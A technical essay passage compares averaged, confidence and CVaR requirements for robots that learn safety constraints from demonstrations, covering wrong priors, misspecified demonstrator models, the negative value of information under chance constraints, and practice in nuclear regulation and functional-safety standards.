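Suppose the posterior gives a 3% chance that some region is forbidden, and a plan is certain to enter that region but is otherwise safe. The plan's violation rate is 1 if the region is forbidden and 0 if it isn't, so the averaged rate is 0.03. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the averaged constraint rejects the plan because 0.03 exceeds ε, while the confidence constraint accepts it because there is a 97% chance that the violation rate is within ε and only 95% is required.

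Whether more demonstrations can settle the matter depends on how often a demonstrator would enter the region if it were allowed. Call that probability w. If the region is forbidden, every demonstration avoids it. If it is allowed, a demonstration avoids it with probability 1 − w. After n demonstrations that all stay out, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds that it is forbidden = prior odds × 1/(1 − w)ⁿ.

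If no task leads through the region, then w = 0, and the probability that the region is forbidden stays at 3% however many demonstrations there are. The two requirements then disagree permanently. If w is one in a million, it takes about 530,000 demonstrations that avoid the region to raise the probability to 5%, at which point the confidence constraint would start to reject the plan too. If w is 1%, 53 are enough. Even if the region is allowed, there is a 59% chance that 53 demonstrations all avoid it, but with more demonstrations someone would eventually walk through it, and both requirements would then accept the plan.

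The requirements disagree permanently here only because 3% lies between ε and δ. If the two limits were equal, the requirements would agree about this plan, because its motion is deterministic. When execution is random, they can disagree permanently even with equal limits. For example, if there is a 10% chance that plan P breaks the constraint on 40% of its runs, and no demonstration can test whether it does, P will always pass the averaged constraint and fail the confidence constraint at ε = δ = 0.05.

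Such gaps are common in practice. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer forbidden states from paths that would have been better by the demonstrator's objective than the one the demonstrator chose. Each better path must break the constraint somewhere, but the learner doesn't know where. A path into the middle of a forbidden area has to cross its edge first, so the edge alone could explain why the demonstrator avoided that path. They prove that if a system moves at most Δx per step, the learner can be certain a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the edge. With continuous motion, the learner can be certain only about the edge itself.

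In the 5 × 5 grid, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. If the learner uses only the fact that visited squares are safe, four demonstrations leave 256 of them. If it also uses the better paths that the demonstrator did not take, three remain. These three sets differ only in two squares, at least one of which must be forbidden, and no task has a better path that crosses only one of the two. A learner that gives the three sets equal probability will therefore assign each of these two squares a two-thirds chance of being forbidden, whatever the demonstrator does next.

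McPherson and colleagues reached the limit with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid. Their algorithm added constraints one at a time, and the fifth was correct. It placed the sixth on the edge of the area the demonstrator had visited, missing the true constraints outside that area.

Some constraints that the data can't tell apart differ in effect only when they are applied to another machine. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish states where a failure has happened from states where it has become inevitable, such as when a car can no longer avoid hitting a tree. They prove that an expert who avoids only the failures has the same best policies as one who avoids every state that leads inevitably to failure. Demonstrations from that expert's car therefore can't show which set of states the expert avoids, and a standard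 learning method recovers the larger set.

The distinction is harmless for the same car, since any plan that avoids the tree must also avoid the points of no return. But it can cause a different car to crash. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. A rule learned from the first car would let the second come within 45 metres of the tree at that speed, which is too close to stop. More demonstrations with the first car would only increase the learner's confidence in the 40-metre limit.

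Many learning methods break ties by assumption. Liu and colleagues describe a common preference for the smallest forbidden set that explains the behaviour. In the example above, this would drop the unvisited region from the constraint and reduce the 3% to zero. Both requirements would then accept the plan, but because of the assumption rather than the demonstrations.

A better remedy is to collect different data. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) points out that for every safe state, some optimal demonstration passes through it and so proves it safe. A designer can therefore ask for a demonstration of a task whose shortest route crosses the doubtful region. This is more informative about the region than a very large number of demonstrations of tasks that gave the demonstrator no reason to go there.

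If nobody can resolve the doubt that more data can't reduce, a planner could treat it differently from the rest. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) averages over the quantities that data can reveal and takes the worst case over those it can't. If a plan enters a region and data can't settle whether that region is forbidden, this rule would assume a violation and reject the plan. It would do so even if the chance of the region being forbidden were one in a billion, so a designer would still need to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

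### A wrong prior

In the unvisited region, the 3% comes entirely from the prior, so any error in the prior carries over into the posterior. The confidence constraint should have rejected the plan if the evidence justified 6%, and the averaged constraint should have accepted it if the evidence justified 0.5%. More data of the same kind won't correct either decision. For each constraint, a wrong prior is most likely to change the decision when the disputed probability is close to that constraint's limit.

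When the data are informative, a wrong prior mainly changes how long each requirement takes to meet. In the clean-run example, suppose the designer's prior is too optimistic by the equivalent of 98 clean runs. After n real runs, the posterior mean is then 1/(n + 100), and the posterior probability of a rate above ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺⁹⁹. The plan meets the averaged constraint before any real runs, so the prior replaces all the evidence that constraint would otherwise require. The confidence constraint still requires 200 runs, about a third fewer than the 298 it would otherwise require.

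The number of runs needed can differ even between two priors that statisticians regard as uninformative. The Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1, reduces the averaged constraint's 98 runs to 49 and the confidence constraint's 298 to about 190.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows how large the effect can be for self-driving cars. A classical analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The paper's method starts from a partial belief that the car meets a design goal a hundred times stricter, and uses the worst prior consistent with that belief. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

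More data nearly removes some of these differences. In the paper's examples, the uniform prior requires 21% more miles than the Jeffreys prior when the record contains one fatality, and 1% more when it contains 43. But the worst-case prior still requires about twelve times as many miles as the uniform prior after 43 fatalities. No number of fatality-free miles will support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor's stated belief doesn't rule out a car that only just meets that goal.

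More data from one environment can weaken the case for safety in another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, which is enough there, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the company needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million miles in the second city, and at 80% it needs 170 million. Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second, because under the worst-case prior a near-perfect record suggests that the first city was unusually easy. Demonstrations from a quiet workshop may similarly be weak evidence about a busy one.

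*The E-Posterior* (2023) proposes a replacement for the ordinary posterior for people who don't fully trust their prior. Ordinary Bayesian assessments are appropriate if the prior represents the user's beliefs. Assessments based on the e-posterior come with a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis in the model is true, but it doesn't cover hypotheses outside the model.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

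More demonstrations don't correct an error in the likelihood, because the learner applies the same wrong assumption to each one. Suppose it assumes that people leave 5 cm more room at the workbench than the rule requires, so it subtracts 5 cm from what it observes. If people actually leave no extra room, the posterior settles 5 cm below the true clearance.

With σ = τ = 10 cm, the true violation rate exceeds 5% in 43% of datasets under the averaged constraint and in 13% under the confidence constraint, compared with 25% and 5% without the bias. The confidence constraint does better because its larger margin for uncertainty happens to cover part of the bias. Collecting more data can make the robot less safe because it shrinks this margin. With a hundred times as much data, τ falls to 1 cm, most of the margin disappears, and the true violation rate exceeds 5% in practically every dataset under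 both constraints. In the limit, both require the same clearance, which gives a true violation rate of 12.6%, even though the posterior is concentrated almost entirely on the wrong rule.

The overly strict position limit that Zhang and colleagues learned for their four-legged robot may be an example of this. They report that the robot's demonstrations fitted the assumed optimality conditions less well than those in the other tasks, and such a misfit is a useful warning.

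Overestimating people's skill makes the learned constraint too strict, while overestimating how much spare room they leave makes it too loose. In a driving experiment, for example, Chou, Berenson and Ozay treated any path that cost less than 90% of the human driver's path as certainly unsafe. If a driver's path cost 25% more than the best safe path, the best path would cost only 80% as much as the driver's, and the learner would wrongly label it unsafe.

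Feedback has the same weakness when it leaves out relevant detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car. Some logs record that the monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. The paper finds that even an assessor who tries to use such logs conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It also notes that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, a learner that sees a person take a detour can't conclude from the detour alone that the direct route was unsafe.

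### A true constraint outside the hypothesis class

If the true constraint isn't among the hypotheses, its posterior probability stays at zero however much data the learner sees. The posterior generally settles on the hypothesis that best predicts the data. Both requirements then converge to a chance constraint for that hypothesis, so their agreement isn't evidence that the plan is safe. The guarantees in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations* require that the learner can represent the true parameter. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* notes more generally that the choice of a model family biases every decision based on it.

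One partial protection is to set aside some posterior probability for "none of the above" and assume that every plan would break the constraint in that case. If a designer sets aside 2%, every plan has an averaged rate of at least 0.02, so the averaged constraint at ε = 0.01 rejects them all. The confidence constraint at δ = 0.05 still has 3 percentage points left, so it can accept plans that are safe under nearly all the listed hypotheses. More data can't reduce the 2% by Bayes' rule, because "none of the above" makes no predictions that the data could contradict.

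*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) proposes a less drastic method. It surrounds each hypothesis's probability model with a set of similar models, plans for the worst model in each set, and then averages over the posterior. When the sets are small, this is close to adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the posterior mean. The extra margin covers models slightly different from the listed ones, but not a forbidden zone that no hypothesis includes.

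## Which requirement should a decision-maker choose?

The two requirements can disagree about a plan no matter how much data arrives, and the choice between them depends mainly on how harm grows with the violation rate. If every violation does the same harm and the harms add up, the averaged constraint fits. If the harm comes from exceeding a stated limit, the confidence constraint fits better. A cap on CVaR suits cases where an unlikely mistake about the constraint would be far worse than the usual ones. All three are hard limits on a probability, and under a hard limit, free and accurate information can lower a planner's score.

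### What the loss function implies

Let L(v) be the loss from using a plan whose true violation rate is v. The planner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it faces an expected loss of

E[L(v(π, θ)) | D].

If each violation causes a loss of c and the plan runs K times, the expected loss is cK·E[v | D]. Two plans with the same average violation rate therefore have the same expected loss, however much each plan's rate varies across hypotheses. If the loss is instead a fixed amount R when v exceeds ε and zero otherwise, the expected loss is R·P(v > ε | D), and a cap on it is a confidence constraint.

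A decision-maker can set the thresholds by the same reasoning. If a shortcut saves 10 minutes and a violation does as much harm as losing 200 minutes, the shortcut is worth taking when its averaged violation rate is below 10/200, so ε = 0.05. If a tighter workshop layout saves a company £20,000, and a violation rate above the legal limit would force a £400,000 recall, the layout is worth adopting when the probability that the rate exceeds the limit is below 20,000/400,000, so δ = 0.05.

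A shortcut that saves 20 minutes would justify ε = 0.10. A designer who uses the same ε for every plan therefore agrees with expected-loss reasoning only for plans with one particular benefit. Anyone who can measure the harm of a violation in the same units as the benefit could drop the limit and subtract the expected harm from each plan's benefit. Fixed limits are mostly useful when people can't agree on the size of that harm, or when a law or contract sets the limit.

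Many real losses fit neither formula. Plan P has a 10% chance of breaking the constraint on 40% of its runs and otherwise never breaks it, while plan Q breaks it on 4% of runs under every hypothesis. The table compares the two plans under four losses.

| Loss | Expected loss, plan P | Expected loss, plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each violation in ten runs | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 for the first violation in ten runs, nothing for later ones | 0.10 | 0.34 |
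| 1 if the long-run violation rate is above 5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| n^1.2 for n violations in a fleet of 1,000 | 133 | 84 |

The second loss fits a robot that somebody switches off after its first violation, and it favours P. The last loss makes a large batch of violations count for more than the same number spread out, and it favours Q. Its exponent is the risk-aversion coefficient for early deaths in reactor accidents, which an advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed setting at 1.2 in 1980, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). With that exponent, one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as about 250 accidents with one death each.

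### The same choice in statistics

Statisticians worked out both cases for tolerance intervals in the 1960s. Aitchison's *Bayesian Tolerance Regions* (1964) used a utility analysis to derive intervals that contain a stated share of a product's measurements with stated posterior confidence. A second paper, in 1966, extended the discussion to intervals that contain the stated share on average.

Chen and van der Vaart (2022), in *Bayesian tolerance regions, with an application to linear mixed models*, write both kinds as a single formula. If q is the share of future measurements that fall inside the interval, the requirement is

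E[ℓ(q) | D] ≥ 1 − α.

With q = 1 − v, setting ℓ(q) = q and α = ε gives the averaged constraint. Setting ℓ(q) = 1 when q is at least 1 − ε, and 0 otherwise, gives the confidence constraint with α = δ. (Chen and van der Vaart call ℓ a loss function, although higher values are better here.)

The pharmaceutical industry appears to prefer the confidence version, according to Chen and van der Vaart. Choi and colleagues note that its tolerance intervals can serve as formal benchmarks in regulatory decisions. One plausible reason for the preference is that a company computes an interval from a few measurements and then applies it to everything it makes, so a bad interval affects every batch. Similarly, a bad learned constraint affects every robot that shares it.

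The extra assurance takes more data. Suppose a company uses the largest of n measurements as its upper limit. The next measurement is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it exceeds the limit with probability 1/(n + 1), and 19 measurements are enough for 95% coverage on average. To have 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 95% of the product, the company needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 measurements. Choi and colleagues give 60 as a rough minimum for their Bayesian version when the prior carries almost no weight. The confidence requirement therefore takes about three times as many measurements, the same ratio as for clean runs of a robot.

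Whether a wide interval is cautious depends on its use. Chen and van der Vaart mention that statisticians call needlessly wide intervals conservative, whereas the drug industry, thinking of its customers, calls them "anti-conservative". A wide range of acceptable potency lets more poor tablets through, while a wide clearance around a workbench protects the person working there.

### Arguments for stating a confidence

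The confidence constraint limits the probability of a mistake that a whole fleet then repeats. Someone who judges plans by expected harm can reply that a 10% chance of 400 violations is no worse than 40 violations for certain. If it is worse, perhaps because 400 injuries would overwhelm a hospital, the loss function should include the extra harm by rising faster than the number of violations. That reply seems right, and it weakens this argument for the confidence constraint, because that constraint ignores how far a plan exceeds the threshold.

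Accountability is a better reason to choose the confidence constraint. A legal limit usually applies to the actual violation rate, which an inspector can estimate from enough runs, whereas nobody can observe a posterior mean. When the remaining doubt is small, a robot that only just meets the averaged constraint has a true rate above the limit in nearly half of datasets, so an operator who would be fined for any excess has good reason to want the confidence constraint. However, most of these excesses are tiny, and few people would care whether the rate was 5.2% or 5%. An inspector would need about 45,000 runs to tell those two rates apart with any reliability.

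A small part of the posterior can dominate its mean, as in the skewed belief of Bloomfield and colleagues' engineer, which has a mean of 0.01. Some people also distrust means for this reason, but switching to a quantile doesn't remove the dependence on the tail. The 95th percentile of the engineer's distribution is about 0.029, and it would also change if the tail were longer or shorter. The mean of a lognormal distribution exceeds the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 224 times the median. A limit on the mean is then stricter than the same limit on the percentile, and most of the risk comes from values above the percentile.

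### Arguments for averaging

The averaged constraint accounts for how likely a violation is under unlikely hypotheses, which the confidence constraint ignores once they fall within the excluded δ. Its weakness is that it weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability, which may be little more than the designer's guess for a region that no demonstrator had reason to enter.

Averaging also has only one parameter, which makes it harder to describe a plan in a flattering way. The workbench robot with a planned clearance of 73.3 cm (μ = 50 cm, σ = τ = 10 cm) keeps its violation rate within 5% with 75% confidence, and within 25% with 95% confidence. A designer who chooses ε and δ after seeing the results can nearly always find a pair that the plan meets, so the designer should fix both beforehand.

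The single number has a drawback too, because it doesn't show whether the risk comes from imprecise steering or from doubt about the rule. Imprecise steering requires better hardware, while doubt about the rule requires asking the people at the bench more questions. A designer who enforces only the averaged constraint can still report the spread of v across the posterior.

The most theoretical argument for averaging is that it fits expected utility, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It does fit if losses are additive, but expected utility supports a penalty for violations rather than a cap on their probability. The difference matters when a planner can gather information before it acts.

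### When free information looks harmful

Suppose a shortcut saves a robot 10 minutes, and the posterior gives a 3% chance that it is forbidden. The robot's motion is deterministic and ε = δ = 0.05, so both requirements allow the shortcut. Now suppose the robot can first run a free test that reveals for certain whether the shortcut is forbidden. The test has a 97% chance of clearing the shortcut, and otherwise the robot has to take the long way, so the average saving is 9.7 minutes, compared with 10 without the test.

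A planner that scores plans by minutes saved and treats safety only as a limit would refuse the test, and would give up to 0.3 minutes to avoid it. The table also includes two imperfect tests.

| Test | Robot takes the shortcut | Chance of a violation | Average minutes saved | Value of the test in minutes | Value if a violation costs 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 10 | | |
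| Perfect | 97% | 0 | 9.7 | −0.3 | +5.7 |
| Detects half of forbidden shortcuts, no false alarms | 98.5% | 1.5% | 9.85 | −0.15 | +2.85 |
| Detects all forbidden shortcuts, false alarm on 57.5% of permitted ones | 41% | 0 | 4.1 | −5.9 | +0.1 |

The last test provides almost no evidence. An alarm raises the probability that the shortcut is forbidden from 3% to only 5.1%, but that exceeds the limit, so the robot gives up the shortcut 59% of the time. Information looked harmful only because the score left out the improvement in safety. When the score includes the harm from violations, all three tests have positive value.

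Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, study this problem for building owners and other managers who must carry out repairs when the probability of failure is too high. They explain why free information can't hurt an agent without such a limit, on average, if its model is right. An agent that sees a test result before acting can follow any rule that links results to actions, including one that ignores the result, so the best rule is at least as good as the best single action. A limit on the believed probability of failure breaks this argument because, after some results, it can rule out the action the agent would have taken without the test.

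The probability limit can also make a test seem more valuable than it is. If the shortcut had a 5.1% chance of being forbidden, the robot couldn't use it. Suppose a test would move this probability to either 4.9% or 5.3%, with equal chances. The robot could then use the shortcut half the time, so the test would appear to be worth 5 minutes. If each violation is counted as 200 minutes, the test is worth only about 0.1 minutes. Pozzi and colleagues prove that almost negligible information can have an arbitrarily large value under such a limit. They also cite an environmental clean-up where people took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

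Optimisation researchers argued about this for more than a decade. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave an example with a chance constraint in which perfect information and sample information both have negative value, and perfect information is worse. Likewise, the perfect test has a lower value than the test that detects half of forbidden shortcuts. Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) that Blau had only sketched his wider objections.

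Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) then represented the problem with a utility function, and information no longer had negative value. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that the utility problem wasn't equivalent to the original and so didn't refute Blau. Jagannathan's own *Response* (1987) offered a counterexample to LaValle's reasoning. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* (1987) reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

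The shortcut example supports LaValle's conclusion. A 200-minute penalty for violations leads to the same decision as the 5% limit for this shortcut, and it makes information valuable again. But the penalty adds violations to the score, which originally left them out, so the planner is solving a different problem.

In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson made a broader criticism. They compared chance constraints with models that include an explicit cost for correcting a shortfall, and judged chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the critics' example was in error. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson considered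 that answer tangential to their analysis.

A designer could avoid the problem by applying the 5% limit to the whole procedure, test included, instead of to the robot's belief after the test. The robot could then ignore the test, so having the test could never reduce the score. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that has a set of possible probabilities and judges each policy by its lowest expected value across that set. Information can have negative value for this agent, but only if the agent isn't allowed to use policies that ignore the signal.

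Under this remedy, the robot could learn from a perfect test that the shortcut is forbidden and take it anyway, because the shortcut is forbidden only 3% of the time and the limit is 5%. Most people would consider a robot that knowingly breaks a rule worse than one that breaks it by mistake. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the law usually treats recklessness, which involves knowing about a risk, more severely than negligence, and that this gives people another reason to avoid learning about risks.

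They propose using penalties and incentives to bring the agent's losses closer to society's. A designer can do the same by keeping the limit and also penalizing the planner for expected violations. In the shortcut example, any penalty above 10 minutes per violation makes the perfect test worth taking. The nearly useless test still looks harmful until the penalty reaches about 196 minutes, so a low penalty fixes only part of the problem.

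This matters for constraint learning because a robot can often ask a person whether it may enter a region. If the planner is scored only on speed, the score favors not asking whenever the current plan is within the limit. Replacing either requirement with a CVaR cap doesn't help, since that is also a limit on what the robot believes. Another approach is to choose the questions separately from the task. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does this by asking for demonstrations where the constraint is most uncertain.

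### What nuclear regulators and safety engineers do

US nuclear regulators chose the mean. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal limited the expected values of various risks, partly because an expected value is a weighted average of the possible probabilities and so already reflects some of the uncertainty. The NRC's 1986 policy on safety goals adopted mean estimates and proposed a guideline that the overall mean frequency of a large radioactive release should be below one in a million per year of reactor operation. According to a 1999 NRC staff paper, the goals account for uncertainty implicitly, through the mean.

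Suppose analysts describe their uncertainty about a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt with a lognormal distribution whose median is 0.3 in 10,000. The advisory committee recommended a mean below 1 in 10,000.

| 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | Mean, per 10,000 years | 95th percentile, per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 9 |

The median is the same in each row, but the reactor in the last row fails the test on the mean because the analysts know so little about it. The reactor in the middle row passes that test, but the analysts are only about 80% confident that its true frequency is below the limit, so a 95% confidence requirement would reject it.

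A numerical limit makes sense only with the statistic it applies to. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed its own goals in 1981 and warned that its numbers were for means and that more conservative estimates of risk would call for higher limits. If a regulator kept the number but replaced the mean with a 95th percentile, the standard would usually become much stricter, even if no one intended that.

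Using the mean didn't settle how to handle uncertainty. The 1986 policy still requires analysts to quantify and understand the important uncertainties, and that year the committee complained that it saw no adequate guidance on using them in decisions. Later NRC guidance separates the randomness of events from uncertainty about the model, which it divides into uncertainty about parameters, the model itself and completeness. A keep-out zone missing from every hypothesis would be a completeness problem, which neither a mean nor a quantile of the posterior would reveal.

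The committee also proposed separate limits for different layers of protection. It thought it would be hard to show with very high confidence that large-scale fuel melting was much rarer than one in 10,000 per year, so it wanted another limit on the probability of a large release if the fuel did melt. A workshop could likewise limit how often a robot comes too close, and limit its speed so that coming too close rarely injures anyone.

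Its proposal also required owners to make further improvements, even if a plant met the limits, when these cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted (with the extra weight for large accidents). In 1983 the NRC restricted its cost-benefit test to plants that missed a safety objective, and the 1986 policy dropped the numerical version of the test. Like the shortcut planner, the 1983 version does not count any benefit from making a plant safer once it is within every limit.

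Functional safety covers systems such as the emergency shutdown of a machine or a chemical plant. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, sets targets for the average probability that such a system fails when needed. At the second of its four levels, this probability must be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average is over time, because hidden faults accumulate between tests, and not over uncertainty about the failure rates. The 2010 edition handles that uncertainty separately. Under one of its two routes for hardware, engineers must improve the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets the target.

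This is close to a confidence constraint with δ = 0.1, although engineers may use classical confidence instead of a posterior.

The difference between the two fields makes some sense. A nuclear risk assessment combines the risks of many rare events into totals that regulators can compare with other risks and with costs, and means are easy to add. A shutdown system has to meet a stated target, often with components that have a record of use, so it is more natural to state how confident we are that it meets the target. A learned keep-out zone has a stated limit but usually no comparable record of use, so neither practice transfers directly.

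### Choosing in practice

The averaged constraint on its own is a reasonable choice if violations are minor, do about the same harm each time and are noticed quickly. It works particularly well when each robot learns a separate constraint from its own user, because the mistakes then largely average out across the fleet. It also takes the fewest simulated runs to check, about a thousand. It is a poor choice if one learned constraint controls a large fleet and nobody would notice repeated violations.

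The confidence constraint suits an externally imposed limit when exceeding that limit has roughly the same consequences however large the excess. The designer should also have enough relevant data that the prior doesn't determine the result. If some hypotheses imply a violation on nearly every run, δ should be well below ε, because the excluded hypotheses can add as much as δ to the averaged violation rate.

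Enforcing both requirements covers a legal limit as well as the expected number of violations. For the workbench robot, this is no more restrictive than enforcing whichever requirement is stricter at the chosen ε and δ. A plan can satisfy both and still break the rule on half its runs under a hypothesis that has a 3% chance of being true.

A cap on CVaR, the mean violation rate over the worst δ of the posterior, would reject that plan, and any plan that meets it also meets the other two requirements. The cap is the best fit for a large fleet that shares one constraint and could seriously injure people, provided the workshop has room for about 5 cm of extra clearance.

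It also requires the most accurate posterior. With 1,000 sampled hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the estimate depends on only the worst 50. At ε = 0.05, a plan that is certain to break the rule under some hypothesis can pass only if that hypothesis's probability is at most 0.25%, and few people can tell a probability of 0.2% from one of 0.5%. If a designer sets aside 2% for "none of the above", every plan fails, because the CVaR is then at least 0.4. The designer then has to apply the cap only to the listed hypotheses and handle the other 2% another way, such as with a small first fleet and people at the bench who report violations.
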